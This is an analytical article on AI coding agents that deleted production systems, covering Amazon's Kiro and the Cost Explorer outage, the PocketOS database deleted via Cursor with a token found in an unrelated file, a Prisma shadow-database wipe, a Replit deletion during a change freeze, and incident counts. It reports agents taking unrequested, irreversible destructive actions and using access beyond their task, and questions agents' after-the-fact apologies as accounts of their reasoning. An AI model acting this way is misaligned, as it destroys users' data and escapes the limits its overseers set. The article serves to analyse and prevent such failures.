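The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants, had been involved in another disruption. Amazon first said that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. These statements are compatible if there was a second incident outside AWS. But there are no public details of what Q Developer did, so the incident is weak evidence about how AWS manages its agents.

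### How Kiro gets an engineer's permissions

Engineers often keep AWS credentials on their computers so they can run commands without signing in each time. Kiro works on the same computer and may be able to use those credentials, as Kiro's *Privacy and security* warns. If Kiro uses them to request a server's deletion, AWS checks whether the engineer's role permits it, and the result is the same whether the engineer or the agent wrote the request.

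Companies may tolerate broad roles for experienced engineers because those engineers rarely use most of their permissions and know which actions are dangerous. An agent that inherits such a role may not have that knowledge and could treat deletion as just another way to fix a problem.

Amazon's claim that Kiro asks first matches AWS's documentation of the command-line version from soon after the outage. According to the January 2026 version of Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*, the agent could read files without asking but needed confirmation to edit them, run commands or send requests to AWS. The engineer could turn off confirmation for one tool or for all of them.

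The desktop version was less strict by August 2026. Its default mode, Autopilot, applies most file edits immediately. Commands still need approval unless they match a list of trusted commands, and an asterisk on that list approves every command. Kiro compares only the beginning of a command with the list, so an engineer who trusts all commands starting with "npm" (a tool for installing software packages) may also approve an unrelated command that follows on the same line.

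The deletion could have happened in at least two ways. Kiro may have asked for confirmation and the engineer may have approved a bad plan, or the engineer may have switched off confirmation earlier and never seen a request. The employee's phrase "without intervention" fits the second possibility better, but Amazon hasn't said which settings the engineer used. Even if Kiro did ask, it asked the person who had given it the task, which is a weaker check than approval from a colleague with no stake in the plan.

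### A narrower role, or a careful engineer

One way to test the explanations is to imagine that either the role or whoever chose the repair had been different. The table assumes that the Financial Times' account of the deletion is correct.

| Who chooses the repair | Role that permits deletion | Role that forbids deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiro, which chooses to delete | Outage, as reported | AWS refuses the request |
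| A careful engineer, who chooses a smaller repair | Probably no outage | Probably no outage |

With a narrower role, the agent would have made the same poor choice, but Cost Explorer would have kept running. This is the best support for Amazon's explanation. It assumes the intended role excluded the deletion, which Amazon implies but hasn't demonstrated. An engineer responsible for Cost Explorer might need to delete parts of it. A simple ban would then block some proper repairs, and Amazon would need a rule about when deletion is allowed.

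A careful engineer with the same broad role would probably not have caused an outage either. Knowing that customers were using the environment, the engineer would have had a strong reason to look for a less disruptive repair. The original fault isn't public, however, and rebuilding may have been the only option. If a smaller repair was available, the agent's decision was also a cause of the outage.

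People do make this kind of mistake. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) describes how a developer at the company accidentally ran a maintenance process on production data. The process deleted records that AWS needed to manage its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. It took more than four hours for engineers to find the cause and stop further damage. At its peak, the failure affected 6.8% of the running load balancers in the region, and full recovery took almost 24 hours. The developer should have needed approval each time to access that data, but AWS had mistakenly made the access permanent.

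The 2012 outage supports Amazon's point that a badly configured role is dangerous whether a person or an agent uses it, but it doesn't show that the agent's involvement in 2025 was a coincidence. The developer in 2012 ran a process on the wrong data without noticing, while Kiro reportedly chose deletion as the best course of action. The agent's involvement was a coincidence only if an engineer with the same task and role would have been about as likely to delete the environment.

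Amazon hasn't published the figures needed to check this. Suppose engineers wrongly choose to delete a production environment in one of every 10,000 repairs, agents do so in one of every 1,000, and 5% of roles allow the deletion. Engineers would then cause an outage in one of every 200,000 repairs, and agents in one of every 20,000. If the company reduced the share of overly broad roles to 0.5%, the agents' rate would fall to one in 200,000, the same as the engineers' rate under the old roles, even though agents would still make the wrong choice ten times as often.

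Counting incidents that involved an agent wouldn't show whether agents contribute to failures either. Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. With adoption that widespread, an agent will often be in use when something fails, even if it played no part.

### Why "user error" and "agent error" are both incomplete

The outage can be both a user error, which explains why the deletion was possible, and an agent error, which explains why Kiro attempted it. The first calls for narrower roles and better checks on access, and the second for a more cautious agent or one that has to show its plan before acting.

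Amazon has varied in how it describes the causes of outages. Engadget notes that the company blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025. Amazon did so although people had built that software and given it permission to make changes. It may have reason to treat Kiro differently, since an agent may work as designed and still choose badly, whereas a bug makes software do something its developers didn't intend. That difference is a reason to examine the agent's choice, which Amazon's public explanation doesn't cover.

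AWS also advises its customers not to stop at human error. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes the method Amazon uses after incidents, in which investigators repeatedly ask why something happened. If they arrive at "human error", they should ask why the error was possible, because it may point to a missing check. Applied to the Financial Times' account, the method gives something like this:

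1. Cost Explorer failed because its environment had been deleted.
2. Kiro deleted it because it judged that to be the best repair.
3. AWS accepted the request because the engineer's role was too broad.
4. Nobody stopped it because the engineer didn't need a colleague's approval.

Amazon has publicly explained the third step and changed its rules to address the fourth. It has not said why Kiro chose deletion, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the task, didn't know that customers were using the environment, or knew and went ahead anyway.

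The Decoder argues that Amazon's new safeguards fit poorly with its claim of user error, because it added them only after the incidents. This isn't a strong objection, since a company that believed an engineer had made a mistake would also want to prevent the next one. AWS tightened its access rules after the human error of 2012, too. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists it as bad practice to identify human error without adding training or automation to prevent it. By that standard, Amazon was right to add safeguards after the outage.

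### What peer review can catch

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. A second engineer might have asked why repairing Cost Explorer required deleting its environment. Peer review is most valuable for changes that are quick to make but slow to undo, as deletions often are.

How well the review works depends on what the second engineer checks, which Amazon hasn't described. If the second engineer approves only access to production, the agent could still delete something afterwards. The rule AWS adopted for its load balancers in 2012 also required approval for access, and it would have prevented the 2012 accident because the developer would have had no access to the data at the time. But an engineer repairing a real fault would probably get access, and so would an agent sharing the engineer's credential.

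A colleague who reviews the exact change is more likely to catch a bad plan. Each approval in AWS DevOps Agent covers a single operation, which comes closer to this. But reviewing every change takes more staff time, and Quinn points out that Amazon was relying on more human review while laying off thousands of employees.

### Later incidents and statements

The dispute resumed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Techzine reported that the site and app were down for nearly six hours early that month. According to Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, an internal document Amazon prepared for a meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to protect its tools, or someone may have checked the claim and found it wrong.

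Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved code written by AI, and that AWS wasn't affected. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread too far. Here too, the AI tool contributed to the mistake, and weak limits made the damage worse. Restricting the tool's permissions wouldn't have helped, because the engineer made the change, but limiting how far any one change could spread might have.

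The Financial Times had also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's permission for changes made with AI. Amazon denied this. The peer review it announced in February applied to production access at AWS, and Amazon didn't present it as a special rule for agents.

AWS has since been more open about the risks of autonomous agents in general. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, reports that AWS published a paper in June warning that unsupervised agents' reasoning tends to lead them into problems. Cost Explorer failed again in July, when it sent customers estimated bills of up to $2.5 trillion. Dina (2026), in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*, attributes this to a unit pricing error.

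By August, one of Kiro's own teams was using an agent for incidents more cautiously. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling. The agent produced a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes and recommended next steps, and the on-call engineer decided what to do. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. Somarouthu says the team can put the other 3.1% behind a gate, and that group would include any request to delete an environment.

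## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and customer records. The deletion took one request and about nine seconds. The agent used a credential it had found in a file, whereas Kiro, in the Cost Explorer outage, reportedly acted with the permissions of the engineer running it. PocketOS got its data back by April 27, but until then its customers had to work without three months of bookings.

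### From a routine task to a deleted database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, it ran into a credential that didn't match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, keeps a customer's data.

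To do that, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which lets programs send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent used the token to send a volumeDelete command, and Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database.

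The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

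Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, also reports that Crane and Railway said the data was back.

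Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports most of this. It prints the same command and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately. But Railway's servers received only the request, so the evidence for what the agent was doing beforehand is Crane's account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

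Crane and Railway describe the backups differently. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

### A token for web addresses that could delete databases

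Both accounts agree that Railway issued the token, but some retellings get this wrong. For example, Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key and, after deleting the database, went looking for the backups. The agent actually made a single call, which deleted both the database and its backups. The provider matters because an AWS customer can write a policy that allows changes to domains and forbids deleting databases. If the credential had come from AWS, the fault would have been mostly in PocketOS's settings.

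Crane says Railway offered no such choice and that every token could do everything. Abdelwahab disagrees in part. Railway has tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a customer can restrict a project token to one environment, such as staging. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

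These narrower tokens are limited in where they work, but apparently not in what they can do there. A staging token would not have worked on a production volume, but Crane wanted to manage the domains of PocketOS's services, which probably required production access. A token restricted to production could still have been used to delete the production database. Only a limit on the type of operation would have allowed the domain changes and blocked the deletion. Railway has a separate sign-in system with finer permissions, but Abdelwahab describes it as a way for outside applications to act for a user.

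An agent that can read files and run commands can use more than the permissions its owner gave it:

usable access = (permissions granted) ∪ (permissions of every credential it can find)

where ∪ means that either source is enough. A company can therefore set an agent's own role correctly and still leave it able to delete production, because somebody once saved a token in an old script. PocketOS could have closed this route by keeping the token in a secret store, letting it expire after use, or running the agent where it could see only the staging files.

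Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which gives them a fixed list of tools and short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true at most for an agent with no other access to Railway. The PocketOS agent could run commands on a computer that held a working token, so it could have bypassed the MCP server and sent the same deletion request.

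### Which safeguards would have stopped the deletion

| Safeguard | Situation on April 24 | Likely result if it had been in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token limited to domain changes | Apparently not available | Railway refuses the request |
| Approval by a person, outside the agent's reach | Missing from the API | The request waits, and Crane probably rejects it |
| 48-hour delay | Only on Railway's website | Crane cancels the deletion |
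| Recent backup that the token can't delete | Railway kept disaster backups, but Crane had only a three-month-old copy | The database is still deleted, but PocketOS loses little data |

PocketOS had written rules for the agent, but Crane says Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own both failed. The agent later quoted a rule that forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but that rule was about git, the program that tracks versions of code, and didn't mention databases. A better-worded rule might have helped, but the model could still have disregarded it, and Crane concludes that the limits have to be in the API and the tokens. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production. Crane doesn't say which of them were switched on, or whether anyone had to approve the command.

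A confirmation step works only if the agent can't complete it itself. Crane suggests that Railway ask for the volume's name before deleting it, as many websites do. This makes a person stop and read, but an agent can look up the name and send it in the next request. A message to Crane's phone would have been much harder for the agent to answer. Even a dry run of the kind Google requires would have protected PocketOS only if a person or a rule had acted on the result.

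Requiring approval would also interrupt the automatic jobs that companies run through the same API to create and delete test systems, perhaps hundreds of times a day. A person would have to review each deletion, or would learn to approve them all without reading. Delaying permanent deletion avoids this interruption. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, and after the incident the company extended this delay to the API and to the backups.

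With the delay, the agent's request would still have gone through, and PocketOS's service might have stopped until someone reversed the deletion. But Crane noticed within ten minutes, well before the two days would have run out. Two days would be too short for an archive that a company opens once a month, and a delay offers little protection if the same token can also cancel it. A delay also covers only the operations that the provider has thought of, so an agent with the database's password can still empty every table without deleting the volume.

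Backups protect against more kinds of mistake because they work however the data was lost. They need to be recent, and no credential that can delete the database should be able to delete them. A company that backs up its data every 24 hours loses at most a day's bookings, or half a day's on average. PocketOS faced losing three months' worth. The token couldn't be used to delete Railway's disaster backups, but Crane apparently didn't know about them and couldn't restore from them himself, so they didn't help the rental companies on Saturday morning.

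### What the apology can and can't show

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane calls this a confession and treats it as testimony. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution with details that come from the chatbot itself.

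The model wrote this reply from a conversation that already contained the deletion, the rules and Crane's question. An apology for carelessness is a likely answer to that question whatever led to the deletion. The reply would probably read much the same whether the agent had assumed that the volume belonged to staging or had made no assumption about the environment at all. The agent's claim to have broken every principle is also doubtful. It quoted two rules, one against guessing and the one about git, and deleting a volume didn't break the git rule as written.

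Replit's coding agent had apologised in similar terms nine months earlier, in July 2025, after deleting live records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, according to Fortune (2025). An engineer could check whether the queries returned nothing, but not whether the agent panicked, which sounds like an explanation a person would give.

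A complete list of the agent's tool calls would show whether it opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environment the volume belonged to. Any reasoning it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence of its motives than the apology it wrote afterwards, though still incomplete.

Engineers could better test whether the agent confused the environments by recreating the situation on a copy and running the agent 100 times from the moment before the deletion, then repeating this with the volume clearly labelled "production". If it deleted the volume in 30 runs without the label and in two with it, confusion about the environment would be a good explanation. If the label made no difference, a repair based on the apology would be the wrong one. Abdelwahab also suggests that agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production, but offers no test of whether this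 happened here.

### Production mistaken for a test copy

In July 2026, a developer on Reddit described losing a personal project's database to an agent running Claude Opus 5. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports of the case, but two of them appear to retell the developer's post.

Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the developer had connected this agent directly to the production database, so it didn't have to look for a credential. The developer had also allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to databases. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

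Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of files, so two tables were missing. The developer recovered or recreated most of the content from backups and other sources. The agent's admission was useful in this case because the agent stopped work and correctly told the developer that the database was gone, which was easy to check.

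Several of the safeguards from the PocketOS case would have helped less here. The command, "prisma migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison, so a developer might well have approved it. A delay on deleting volumes wouldn't have applied, because the volume wasn't deleted. The loss would have been prevented by an account that could only read the production database, or by a tool that refused to use a database full of real data as its disposable copy. Prisma's maker took the second approach. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announced that version 8 would have no shadow database and no reset command.

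Sometimes the mistake is already in the project's settings. Two weeks earlier, the software engineer Bruno Lemos had asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests, which finish by clearing the test database. The address listed for that database was that of the live one, so the clean-up erased production users, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026). An engineer who ran the same tests would presumably have erased them too. The agent could have checked the address first, but correcting the address is a more reliable remedy than using a more cautious model.

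### The Swedish television series

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown that day but knew nothing about any AI. The story soon spread abroad, and *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) added that the premiere had moved from November 22 to 2027.

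TV4 then investigated. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on October 19 that the broadcaster had found that a person deleted the series by mistake, a backup failed, and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again. TV4 hasn't published its evidence, but its finding is the only one based on a named investigation, so the case shouldn't count as damage by an agent unless new evidence emerges. A separate, working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an AI deleted it.

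### How often agents cause this kind of damage

The PocketOS case is strong evidence that this kind of failure is possible and of how it happened, because the hosting company confirmed the command. Reports like these can't establish how often such failures happen, since that requires knowing how many times agents did similar work without causing damage.

The largest collection so far comes from Cyera, a data security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (May 2026), Halamish and Tokarev reported 188 cases since September 2023 in which AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker. They started with 7,246 public records from sources including incident databases, news stories and developers' discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including the 188.

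Halamish and Tokarev drew on trackers run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's monitor also lists entries that aren't incidents. One OECD entry, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), covers a security company's survey in which 80% of firms using agents had seen unexpected behaviour. Screening should remove entries like that, but Halamish and Tokarev don't report how often the model and the reviewers disagreed, or how often two reviewers disagreed with each other.

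The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188. Cases may appear in more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They blame the agent for the Cost Explorer outage without mentioning that Amazon disputes this. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane and Railway had said a month earlier that it was recovered. Their examples include a wiped home computer and a transfer between one person's cryptocurrency wallets, which are real harms but not obviously harms to an organisation.

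Cyera also benefits if companies worry about agents. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) presents the problem alongside the launch of Agent Guardian, a product meant to address it. This commercial interest doesn't make the cases false, and many of them link to public reports, but it is a reason to treat 188 as one vendor's count under its own definition.

Even a perfect count would leave out the denominator. The rate of damage is

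rate = (reported cases) ÷ (share of cases that people report × number of agent runs)

If agents completed 10 million comparable runs and people reported one case in ten, the 188 reports would represent 1,880 cases, or about one in 5,300 runs. If agents completed a billion runs and people reported half of the cases, the rate would be about one in 2.7 million, 500 times lower. Cyera's data give no reason to prefer either estimate. The 2.6% obtained by dividing 188 by the 7,246 records is only the share of collected records that met the definition.

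Halamish and Tokarev think the count is too low, because companies often keep such incidents quiet. They are probably right, especially about leaked passwords and excessive permissions, which may leave no visible damage. But publicity can also inflate the count. Deleting a database makes international news when an agent does it, but usually not when an employee does. The Swedish story would have entered many lists of AI failures if the people collecting incidents had stopped on October 15.

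The trend in reported cases is also ambiguous. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If use grew twentyfold while reported cases grew tenfold, each run would be half as likely as before to end in a reported case, though the total harm would still have grown.

The companies that run these systems could estimate how often such incidents happen better than outside collectors can, because they can count the runs. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. Most involved agents running with full access and no protective sandbox, but he gave no rate. Railway's new delay also lets it count how many deletions customers reverse within 48 hours and, where it can identify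 the sender, compare those sent by agents with those sent by people.
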